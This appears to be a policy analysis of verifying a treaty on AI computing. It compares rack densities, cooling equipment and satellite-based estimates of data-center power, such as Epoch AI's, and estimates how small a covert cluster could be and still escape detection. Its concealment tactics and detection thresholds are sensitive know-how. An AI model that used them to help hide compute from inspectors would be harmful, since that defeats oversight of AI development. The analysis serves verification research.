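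A violator who chose these servers would not need to buy cold plates, manifolds or coolant distribution units, and so would leave no trace in that trade. The racks are also lighter. Nvidia puts a rack of four H100 servers at about 680 kg, or 0.7 tonnes per square metre, a third of an NVL72's load. An operator can also spread the servers out. The design guide includes a layout with one H100 server per rack, at 10.2 kW, which is the density of an ordinary data center. In another example, a hall can supply only 260 kW of cooling to racks that release 358 kW, but leaving one empty position between racks raises the available cooling to 460 kW. A state could use the same spacing to put AI servers into an existing data center without rebuilding the room, provided the outdoor cooling equipment has spare capacity.

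The main drawback is slower networking between servers. Within one air-cooled server, the eight B200s exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second each, as in an NVL72. A ninth chip has to be in another server, and the link to it is 18 times slower. (The 1.8 terabytes counts traffic in both directions and the network's 400 gigabits only one, so the ratio is 18 rather than 36.) According to Huawei's paper, many operators therefore confine the parts of a computation that exchange the most data to one server, which limits how widely they can divide a model. The paper singles out models built from many "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few work on each piece of text, because their chips must exchange data constantly. The slower links most hinder a violator who wants to run such models quickly for many users. They matter less for training, since developers trained a generation of large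 models on H100 servers with the same eight-chip limit.

Air cooling needs extra power for fans, which the servers' power ratings already include, so comparing ratings puts a bound on the extra power. Per H100-equivalent, an air-cooled B200 server draws 0.79 kW and a liquid-cooled NVL72 rack draws 0.66 to 0.73 kW, depending on whether the rack is rated at 120 kW or 132 kW. Air cooling therefore uses 8% to 19% more power in the racks, or 0.6 to 1.3 MW more for the whole cluster, though part of that gap reflects differences other than fans. The building's air handlers add to this, but the extra power is a small burden for a state that has decided to break a treaty.

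Fans are also loud. Nvidia gives 98.7 decibels for one H100 server at 80% fan speed and almost 114 for 32 of them, which it compares to a major rock concert. With the same logarithmic scaling, 1,250 servers would produce about 130 decibels of acoustic power. Solid walls block much of this noise, but large air openings would let more of it out.

An air-cooled cluster could use those openings. Its lower density may let the operator blow hot air out of the sides of the building, which Epoch AI rules out for very dense halls. Nvidia's guide allows filtered outdoor air in the hall, and its H100 server can run on air at up to 30 °C, so in northern Europe this could work nearly all year without chillers or towers. The guide specifies at least 4.4 cubic metres of air a minute per kilowatt, which comes to 630 cubic metres a second for 8.5 MW. If the air enters at 2.5 metres a second, the building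 needs about 250 square metres of intake louvres and a similar area for the exhaust. Although it would still release all its heat, the building would look more like a cryptocurrency mine or a livestock barn from above than an AI data center.

The extra floor space is more a nuisance than an obstacle, because it can be spread across several buildings. Nvidia limits the cable between an H100 server and its first switch to 50 metres, but allows 500 metres between switches. Each group of 32 servers could therefore have its own building on an industrial estate. A group of B200 servers would draw about 0.5 MW, and the cluster would need 18 groups. No single building would need much cooling, although the estate would still draw the cluster's full power from the grid.

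### CloudMatrix 384 spreads out and pays in heat

Huawei's designers, like Nvidia's, had to connect many chips closely enough to work as one, but they did it without dense racks. Their system has 384 Ascend 910 chips in 12 racks of 32, and another four racks hold only switches. The 16 racks average about 35 kW each, less than a rack of four H100 servers.

Copper cannot carry the signals between racks, so Huawei uses optical fibre. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical transceivers in each system. Nvidia announced a similar design in 2022, with 256 H100s joined by fibre, but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. Huawei's paper reports a bandwidth loss between servers of under 3% and an added delay of less than a millionth of a second. If those figures hold up, a large group of chips doesn't need short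 copper cables, and a violator could have fast links without 120 kW racks.

CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power as an NVL72 for the same 16-bit computing, according to Tom's Hardware, or 2.5 times as much, according to Patel and colleagues. Optics is part of the reason, but the chips matter more: each is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, so the operator needs over three times as many. Both power figures come from outside Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that one system draws 4.1 times the power of an NVL72, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 3.9 times. With the higher multiple, the site would draw 19.6 MW instead of 18.4. The speed figure comes from Huawei itself. A vice-president of its cloud business put it at up to 300 petaflops at a Beijing conference in May 2025, as reported by 张 in *华为云黄瑾*, and said that clusters were already running in Wuhu, Gui'an and Inner Mongolia.

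CloudMatrix's inefficiency would make a covert site harder to hide, because the site would release 24 MW, more than twice the heat of an NVL72 site, from the largest hall of the four. Patel and colleagues argue that the inefficiency hardly matters to China, which has electricity to spare and is short of chips, and they are right about cost. A Chinese operator using CloudMatrix would not have to smuggle Nvidia hardware, but its purchases would still leave traces. The 33 systems need about 228,000 transceivers, and Patel and colleagues report that the chips have relied on foreign-made silicon and memory.

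Racks of moderate density can be cooled by air or liquid. Air can cool 35 kW, as the H100 design shows, but Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* lists liquid cooling for an older rack of 64 chips that draws at most 43 kW. An inspector therefore can't rule out coolant pipes in a cluster of this density, or AI chips at a site without such pipes.

Huawei is now moving towards dense racks too. Its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* describe a cabinet with 64 newer chips, about 100 kW of power and a mix of liquid and air cooling. Each cabinet provides 31.1 petaflops of 16-bit computing, so matching 10,000 H100s would take 319 cabinets and, if each draws the full 100 kW, 32 MW. Huawei also uses 100 kW to describe the power supply, so actual consumption may be lower. At the full 100 kW, the denser product would need considerably more power than CloudMatrix for the same compute, which is another example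 of a denser rack not being more efficient.

### Heat per square metre of building

Dividing facility power by hall area gives the heat a building must remove per square metre of floor. A similar calculation gives an estimate of the area its outdoor cooling equipment needs. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers as long boxes rated at a few hundred tons each, where a ton is a unit of cooling equal to 3.5 kW. A 300-ton chiller therefore removes about 1.05 MW of heat. It is roughly 10 metres long and a little over 2 metres wide, so with space for air to circulate it occupies perhaps 50 square metres of ground or roof.

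| Build | Heat per m² of hall | 300-ton chillers | Their area, as a share of the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 7.5 kW | 14 | 29% |
| B200 servers | 8.1 kW | 9 | 33% |
| NVL72 | 17.8 kW | 8 | 69% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 7.3 kW | 18 | 27% |

The three lower-density builds produce similar amounts of heat per square metre of floor, although their total heat differs by more than a factor of two. The NVL72 hall produces much more per square metre. Its floor is 76% smaller than the H100 build's, but its heat is only 44% lower. Compared with the B200 servers, its floor is 58% smaller and its heat 6% lower. The hall covers 580 square metres, about the size of a small supermarket, and eight chillers beside it would cover more than two-thirds as much ground. Few shops or warehouses of that size have so much cooling equipment.

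These intensities assume 6.25 square metres per rack. Using the guide's minimum of 1.8 for every hall would more than triple all four values but leave their order unchanged. A more serious problem is that data centers also hold transformers, batteries and pumps, whose size depends on power rather than the number of racks. A real NVL72 building would therefore be larger than 580 square metres, and its intensity would be lower than the table suggests, though still well above the others.

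Better chips also make an array of cooling towers beside a small building a less reliable clue. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such arrays make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The H100 build is clearly above that range, but both Blackwell builds are close to it, so their operators might reasonably choose air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use.

A violator could also put the 93 dense cabinets in one corner of a 5,000-square-metre warehouse instead of a small building. The heat would then fall to about 2 kW per square metre of floor, and eight chillers on a roof that size might pass for those of a cold store or a factory. The unusual ratio of cooling to floor area therefore exposes only a violator who chooses a small building, unless the heat leaves by some other route, such as a river. An operator with air-cooled B200 servers could use the same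 warehouse, with about the same number of chillers on the roof.

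## Epoch AI's survey: estimating power from cooling equipment seen by satellite

Epoch AI has used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate the power of many of the world's largest AI data centers. Its database is the best public evidence of how much an outsider can learn from such equipment. But companies had announced these sites, applied for permits to build them or talked about them to journalists, and no state was trying to hide them. The survey is therefore much better evidence on whether analysts can measure a known AI site than on whether they could find an undisclosed one.

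### How analysts find and recognise a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, candidate sites come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, the institute learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. The analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and confirmed the owner by comparing them with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, they found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

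The Mississippi case is the closest of these to a search for a hidden site, but the analysts already knew the owner, what the owner's buildings look like, and which county to search. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and China is roughly 5,000 times as large.

To distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for three features together:

- Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof.
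- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of long boxes beside the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China a building often encloses it.

Each feature is common by itself, since factories have substations and hospitals have both generators and chillers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds a way to rule buildings out. A hall of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. The study's author, a trained imagery analyst, also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not independent. She warns that a substation next to a data center may serve somebody else.

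Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This check is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now install much less backup than they need at full load.

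### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about power. The team collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. An analyst enters the type of machine, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers, and the model returns the heat it can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

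IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for the heat that cooling equipment must also remove from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for another value.

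At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. An industry rule of thumb equates three gallons a minute with one cooling-tower ton, or about 4.4 kW of heat. This ton is larger than the 3.5 kW ton used for chillers because a tower also removes the heat from the chiller's motor. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, which is less than 1% above the estimate from the image.

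Most estimates will not be that accurate. According to the specifications, a machine's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. An earlier version of the method, quoted by 404 Media, attributed this range to fan speed, while the current version refers more broadly to the "operating point". In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. Where another estimate was available, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value, and Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data and some of the reference values are estimates.

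Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the machines for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which they considered unrealistic for its size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for the same fan area.

Analysts can combine several kinds of evidence at well-documented sites. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Even a rough count of cooling equipment can refute an exaggerated claim. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports only 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2. Doubling that figure to allow for the model's worst error gives 700 MW, still well short of a gigawatt.

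### Meta Eagle Mountain, from image to compute

Meta's data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah, has two buildings with dry coolers outside. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates the site's IT power at 133 MW from the cooling model and regulatory filings. At the usual peak PUE of 1.2, facility power is about 160 MW.

By a rough calculation, the coolers must move about 7,350 cubic metres of air a second to remove 133 MW of heat with a 15 °C rise in air temperature. If each fan is a little under a metre across and moves five cubic metres a second, an analyst would have to count around 1,500 fans at the site. A 10 MW cluster would need about 110.

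The next step is to work out which chips are inside. The image contains no information about this, so Epoch AI infers the chip from what the owner was buying when the building opened. For Eagle Mountain it assumes Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300 rack. The calculation below uses HPE's rating of 132 kW for that rack, Epoch AI's allowance of 14% for switches and other equipment outside the AI servers, and an assumption that a B300 matches the B200's speed of 4.5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers:

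- Power per chip: 132 kW ÷ 72 × 1.14 = 2.09 kW
- Number of chips: 133,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW = about 63,600, or 880 racks
- Total speed: 63,600 × 4.5 × 10^15 = 2.9 × 10^20 operations a second
- H100-equivalents: 2.9 × 10^20 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 = about 145,000

Epoch AI's own figures are about 4% higher, at 3.0 × 10^20 operations a second and 151,000 H100-equivalents. The gap probably comes from slightly different chip and server specifications.

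If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the true total could be anywhere from 108,000 to 211,000 H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chip could matter even more. If the halls held H100s, the same 133 MW would support only about 94,000 of them. Huawei's chips need even more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each, compared with 0.88 kW at Eagle Mountain. So 10 MW of IT power at an unknown site could support anywhere from about 4,800 to 11,400 H100-equivalents, even if the power estimate were exact. Epoch AI can narrow this range for declared sites with records of who owns which chips, but a covert operator's chips might not appear in any such records.

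### Signs that a site is running

Installed coolers show only how much heat a site could release. To tell whether the site is running, analysts look for coloured smudges on the fans. A satellite typically records red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour.

Epoch AI judged that Eagle Mountain was still undergoing tests on 8 September 2025, because construction equipment stood on unfinished ground and only a few fans showed smudges. It assumed that testing would take 90 days, which put the start of operations on 7 December. The next good evidence was an image from early May 2026, in which Epoch AI saw cars parked at the entrances and smudges on many of the fans.

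The evidence required varies from site to site. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts a site with a few spinning fans and unfinished ground as 0 MW. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* counts 87 MW for a building with no reported smudges, because construction had stopped and the structure had been complete for about six months. At Horinger, vapour above the cooling towers was another clue. Spinning fans are good evidence that a site is releasing heat, but they don't show what its computers are doing or how hard they are working. Epoch AI says average consumption at the data centers it covers is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

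The gap between images is a serious weakness for an arms-control inspector. A site as large as Eagle Mountain, running at 40% of its chips' 16-bit speed, could complete 10^27 operations in the nearly eight months between September and May. That equals the highest of the legal limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. However, Epoch AI lists only two high-resolution images of the site, and a government could afford many more.

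### What the survey covers

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, and gave the share as about 15%. The other 85% or so lay outside the database.

Coverage has tripled since then. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, put it at 26% at the end of March, when the database held 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44%, across 86 sites. The estimate for 6 November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because the total number of chips also has to be estimated.

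Most of the other 55% is not really hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and says many data centers below 100 MW are missing. It also covers some countries far better than others. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

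Comparing the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number analysts have located would not reveal a covert cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips made up only 0.05% of the world's total in March 2026, which is less than the uncertainty in either number. The comparison could work only if manufacturers and customs offices tracked chips individually.

### What density changes in the images

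Analysts can often identify the cooling equipment outside a hall, but they cannot tell for certain from it how the chips inside are cooled. Chillers and cooling towers can serve either CDUs or the air handlers of an air-cooled hall. Dry coolers are a better clue to liquid cooling because they supply warm water, and data centers use water that warm mainly for direct liquid cooling. However, operators in cold places can also use dry coolers for air-cooled halls.

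An analyst should be careful with Epoch AI's label "dry cooler" at Eagle Mountain, because it describes the main equipment correctly but doesn't account for the whole system. Summer afternoons there often pass 30 °C, while by the earlier estimate for coolant at 35 °C, a dry cooler alone would be enough only up to about 21 °C. The site may have oversized coolers, spray water on them in summer or use chillers as well.

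The switch to warm-water cooling may also make fans harder to count. In Omaha, each 5.5-metre fan corresponds to about 15 MW of cooling and spans 18 pixels in a 30-centimetre image. A site the size of Eagle Mountain would need ten or so. A dry cooler's fan, if it is 90 centimetres across, spans only three pixels, and the analyst must count or estimate around 1,500 of them instead of ten or so. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that cooling-tower fans are distinct in ordinary high-resolution images, while the fans on air-cooled chillers generally show only in the sharpest. A large bank of dry coolers is still easy to see, but its capacity in megawatts may be harder to estimate.

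More cooling per square metre of building can help distinguish an AI site from other data centers. The best example in the survey is Huawei's Horinger campus, where builders began clearing land for three zones at the same time. Epoch AI classifies the western and southern zones as AI sites because of their cooling capacity, and excludes the northern zone because it has too little. Cooling per building also exposed the mistake at Fairwater. Both comparisons worked because the analysts already knew that the buildings were data centers.

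The ratio is less reliable for comparing different sites. Khazna, an Emirati company, advertised its data center in Ajman as designed for AI, with 100 MW of capacity and a footprint of 100,000 square metres. That is 1 kW per square metre, compared with 7 to 18 kW for the computing halls in the four-build example. Most of the difference is probably because a company's "footprint" can include offices, roads and electrical yards. An analyst who divides cooling capacity by the wrong area could easily miss a dense hall.

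Amazon's standard data centers are an even clearer exception, and the cooling model does not cover them. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser, and the airflow calculation supports this. But a covert operator could already use the design with less dense racks, copying a type of building that Amazon uses openly and that Epoch AI's analysts cannot yet measure from above.

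### Tents at Meta's Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, combines ordinary data centers, rented halls and rows of weatherproof tents full of AI servers. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated 471 MW of IT power and 536,000 H100-equivalents there in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, each tent takes about three months to build, compared with two to three years for the campus's conventional buildings.

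Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the tents use factory-made power and cooling modules but have no backup diesel generators, which are one of Epoch AI's three identifying features. An analyst who insisted on seeing all three would rule the tents out. A covert operator could also go without generators, because a power cut would delay a training run but not interrupt service to customers.

In August 2026 a drone with an infrared camera recorded hot roof vents on four of the six tents in one group. Epoch AI counted 138.8 MW of turbine capacity running at the nearby gas-fired power plant. That was 69% of the plant's total, close to the two-thirds of tents with hot vents. If those turbines supplied only the four tents, each tent drew up to 35 MW. At that density, a 10 MW covert cluster would fit in less than a third of a tent. AI hardware this dense evidently doesn't need a purpose-built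 hall, so a building's shape is weak evidence of what it contains.

The tents themselves were easy to find. They stand at a campus that Meta advertises, and the turbines and cooling modules are in the open. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, describes in *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* how it identified the tents from documents and satellite images.

Short construction times would also leave a verifier less time to spot a site being built. Satellites are best at showing construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists, because clearing land and erecting a large building visibly change a site for many months. If a hall goes up in three months, a verifier who checks an area twice a year could see bare ground in one image and a finished site in the next.

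Prometheus also shows that plans are a poor guide to how a site will develop. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected the campus to exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. The October estimate is 471 MW of IT power, or about 565 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI now expects 1,022 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028.

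### Ajman and the limits of imagery

The Federation of American Scientists checked Khazna's announcements about its Ajman site against satellite images. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, which matches a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showing disturbed earth within a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been. Builders are unlikely to have finished the steel in the 18 days between the image and the announcement, because later images show workers still laying the base in May and June and the steel only nearing completion in August.

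The company also pushed back its schedule. It first promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, the case is good evidence that analysts can use images to check a builder's claims about a known site. Images can also record details that a roof later covers. For example, the foundations of an unfinished hall may show where the rows of racks will go.

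The study gives much less reason for optimism about finding sites from scratch. It deals mainly with data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and reports that even these can look too generic for an analyst to recognise without knowing the location. Smaller ones may be inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. Clouds block the view, and ordinary photographs don't show the inside of a finished hall. The features analysts look for are also based mostly on American sites. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors.

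Price is an obstacle for researchers, though less so for governments. According to the study, commercial imagery costs roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, and images sharp enough to show individual fans would probably cost far more. Governments also have their own satellites, but it is unknown how well their analysts can identify data centers.

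The earliest image in the Ajman study, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units near a power station. The author could identify the site as a future data center because Khazna announced the project five months later. A government building a covert cluster would make no such announcement, and an analyst would have little reason to single out a similar site from other construction.

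## How small a site can be and still be found

In the most specific published estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is hiding them. They expect detection to become much harder below that size. If a state conceals its sites, they think a verifier could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

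A detection threshold is the size below which a method stops finding sites reliably. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, so their threshold is in megawatts, whereas a treaty limits computing. Newer chips change how much computing each megawatt supports.

### The test behind the threshold

The 10 MW figure rests mainly on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program for recognising data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

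The test is good evidence that the program is unreliable below 10 MW, but four sites are too few to show that it always fails there. A program that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real drop in performance could be anywhere in that range. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents in NVL72 racks would also be in that range, drawing about 4 MW.

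Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW Clymer tested, so the perfect score on those sites is hard to interpret. If there were ten, a program that recognised only three in four such sites would still have about a 6% chance of recognising all ten.

The score also doesn't measure how many false alarms the program raises. A program that labelled every building a data center would still find all the real ones.

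Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number comes from "a single open-research analysis". They argue that one such study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest site anyone could find. The test is much stronger evidence that satellites can recognise many ordinary data centers above 10 MW than that they cannot find anything smaller.

### Cooling equipment at three sizes

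There is also a physical reason to expect detection to get harder at about this size. Operators of small clusters can use cooling equipment that many other buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three cluster sizes with American building statistics:

| Cluster | Power | Likely outdoor cooling | How common it is on commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
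| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers like those of ordinary air conditioners | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Central chillers tend to be in large buildings. They serve 19% of floor space but only 3% of buildings, so the average building with chillers is about six times the size of the average commercial building. Fewer than 3% of small buildings, then, probably have a chiller plant. Koopmanschap and Barten call such a plant "unremarkable", which may be too pessimistic if a verifier can also measure the building. But even if only 1% of small buildings had chillers, that would be 10,000 of every million.

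Packaged air conditioners serve 58% of floor space and 43% of buildings, so they are common on buildings of nearly every size and do not help identify a hidden cluster.

### How many data centers there are to check

A violator could also hide AI chips inside an ordinary data center, where the building's purpose would not reveal them. The number of candidate sites then matters more than their appearance. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which puts the number above 1 MW between 335 and 30,000.

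Pilz and Heim were only 70% confident in the 10 MW range. They thought the range was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese sites and many sites that companies run for themselves. Their estimate also predates most of the recent AI construction.

An inspection team that visited two sites a week would need 13 years for the 1,325 larger sites and nearly 290 years for the 30,000 smaller ones. Ten teams could cover the larger sites in little more than a year, but covering the smaller ones as quickly would take hundreds of teams. Even then, inspectors would have seen only buildings already listed as data centers.

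Electricity records have the same problem. A steady load of 100 kW looks like that of a business with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers. At 1 MW, large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges use power in a similar way.

### What concealment changes

All of this assumes that the operator is not trying to hide the site. In Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of the methods, satellites can detect an unconcealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents but not one of 1,000. Aircraft and drones are partly effective at 1,000 because they can photograph from the side and resolve details of a few centimetres. If the operator conceals the site, satellites, aircraft and power records all fail at 10,000 and are only partly effective at 100,000.

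A state can also refuse to let aircraft fly over its territory. Getting power records requires the electricity company's cooperation, and a violator can avoid appearing in them by generating power on site.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. The two methods are only partly independent, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them independent. Both work less well on smaller sites, and a state that can build its own generators can probably disguise a roof too. A verifier who multiplied the two methods' chances of missing a site would therefore overestimate the chance of catching a violator.

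Other methods mostly help once a site is already suspected. Sensors near a building can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even if the computers are underground, but someone has to know where to put them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. They add that an operator could damp the vibrations. Intercepting network traffic is also difficult because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the cluster, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

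Koopmanschap and Barten use chip sales, rather than buildings, to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and take this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

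This bound rules out very little that a violator would want to build, because a million H100-equivalents in NVL72 racks would draw about 800 MW. It also holds only if the known owners are honest. A government could order a company on its territory to move chips from a known data center to a secret one, and the sales records would not change.

### Ten megawatts in chips

The server ratings give a more exact conversion than Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 kW per chip. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to 10.2 kW. An NVL72 rack delivers 180 petaflops at 16 bits against 0.99 for an H100, so it equals about 182 H100s, and it draws 120 to 132 kW:

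- H100 servers: 10,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW = 980 servers; 980 × 8 = 7,840 H100-equivalents
- NVL72 at 120 kW: 10,000 ÷ 120 = 83 racks; 83 × 182 = 15,100 H100-equivalents
- NVL72 at 132 kW: 10,000 ÷ 132 = 76 racks; 76 × 182 = 13,800 H100-equivalents

These figures leave no power for the wider network, storage or cooling. Adding them with the same assumptions as in the four-way comparison lowers both totals:

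| What the 10 MW includes | H100 servers | NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers only | 7,800 | 13,800–15,100 |
| All computers, with network and storage | 7,000 | 12,500 |
| The whole site, with 30% for cooling and losses | 5,400 | 9,700 |

An estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good for a Blackwell site with a facility power of 10 MW, but it is nearly twice what an H100 site of that power could hold. The distinction between facility power and IT power matters when a verifier uses Clymer's results, because a data center's advertised capacity can mean either.

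In every row, the NVL72 site holds about 1.8 times as much computing as the H100 site. Most of the difference comes from the chip, since 10 MW of air-cooled B200 servers, including their network and storage, would hold about 11,800 H100-equivalents. If a threshold is fixed in megawatts, the amount of computing that fits under it will grow every year. If computing per watt continues to grow 1.6 times a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, a site with the same power as the one that holds 12,500 H100-equivalents in the table would hold 32,000 in two years.

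The sites that Clymer's program missed show what this could mean for a treaty. Suppose a violator filled sites of the same power with NVL72 racks, treating each capacity as IT power, and ran the chips at 40% of their rated speed:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to complete 10^24 operations | Time to complete 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 630 | 47 days | 15 months |
| 1.2 MW | 1,500 | 19 days | 6 months |
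| 3.2 MW | 4,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| 10 MW | 12,500 | 2 days | 3 weeks |

The strictest training limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10^24 operations. Any of the four missed sites could exceed it in less than seven weeks, but even the 10 MW site would need more than six years to exceed a limit of 10^27.

### Sites of one to ten racks

Koopmanschap and Barten base their description of small sites on products sold by Vertiv and Schneider Electric. Their example for 100 H100-equivalents is the SmartMod, a data center in a 12-metre container that Vertiv described in a 2018 datasheet. Between two and six cooling units stand in line with the racks and send heat to condensers outside. These units cool air, so they cannot directly supply liquid coolant to the cold plates of an NVL72.

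The example is dated, but its conclusion still holds. One NVL72 rack provides 182 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as in the example, and an operator could pair it with one of Supermicro's liquid-to-air units. The container's air conditioners would then have to remove at least 120 kW, or 34 tons of refrigeration. Engineers often allow about one ton for every 37 square metres of office space, so the outdoor equipment would suit an office building of about 1,300 square metres, and few analysts would notice it.

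The examples for 1,000 H100-equivalents are designs of about 1 MW with air-cooled chillers. Despite their name, these chillers supply cold water, which can cool either a room's air or the liquid in the racks. One of the cited designs, Vertiv's MegaMod CoolChip, is a product for liquid-cooled servers. A site that matches this description from the outside could therefore still contain dense racks.

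Ten NVL72 racks provide about 1,800 H100-equivalents and draw 1.45 MW, including their share of the network. They would need two CDUs of the size HPE specifies and two 300-ton chillers outdoors. In a cool climate, the operator could replace the chillers with dry coolers, which would need about 16 fans in total at the airflow assumed for Eagle Mountain.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the share of buildings with cooling towers, chillers and packaged air conditioners, but no figure for dry coolers. Without one, nobody can say how many false alarms a search for dry coolers would cause. Factories and cold stores use similar machines, so a bank of 16 fans is unlikely to stand out on an industrial estate, though it might look odd beside a small office.

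An inspector inside the building could recognise dense racks by their busways and coolant pipes, but a verifier on the street would see two ordinary chillers whether or not the racks were dense.

### Limits that a single server would exceed

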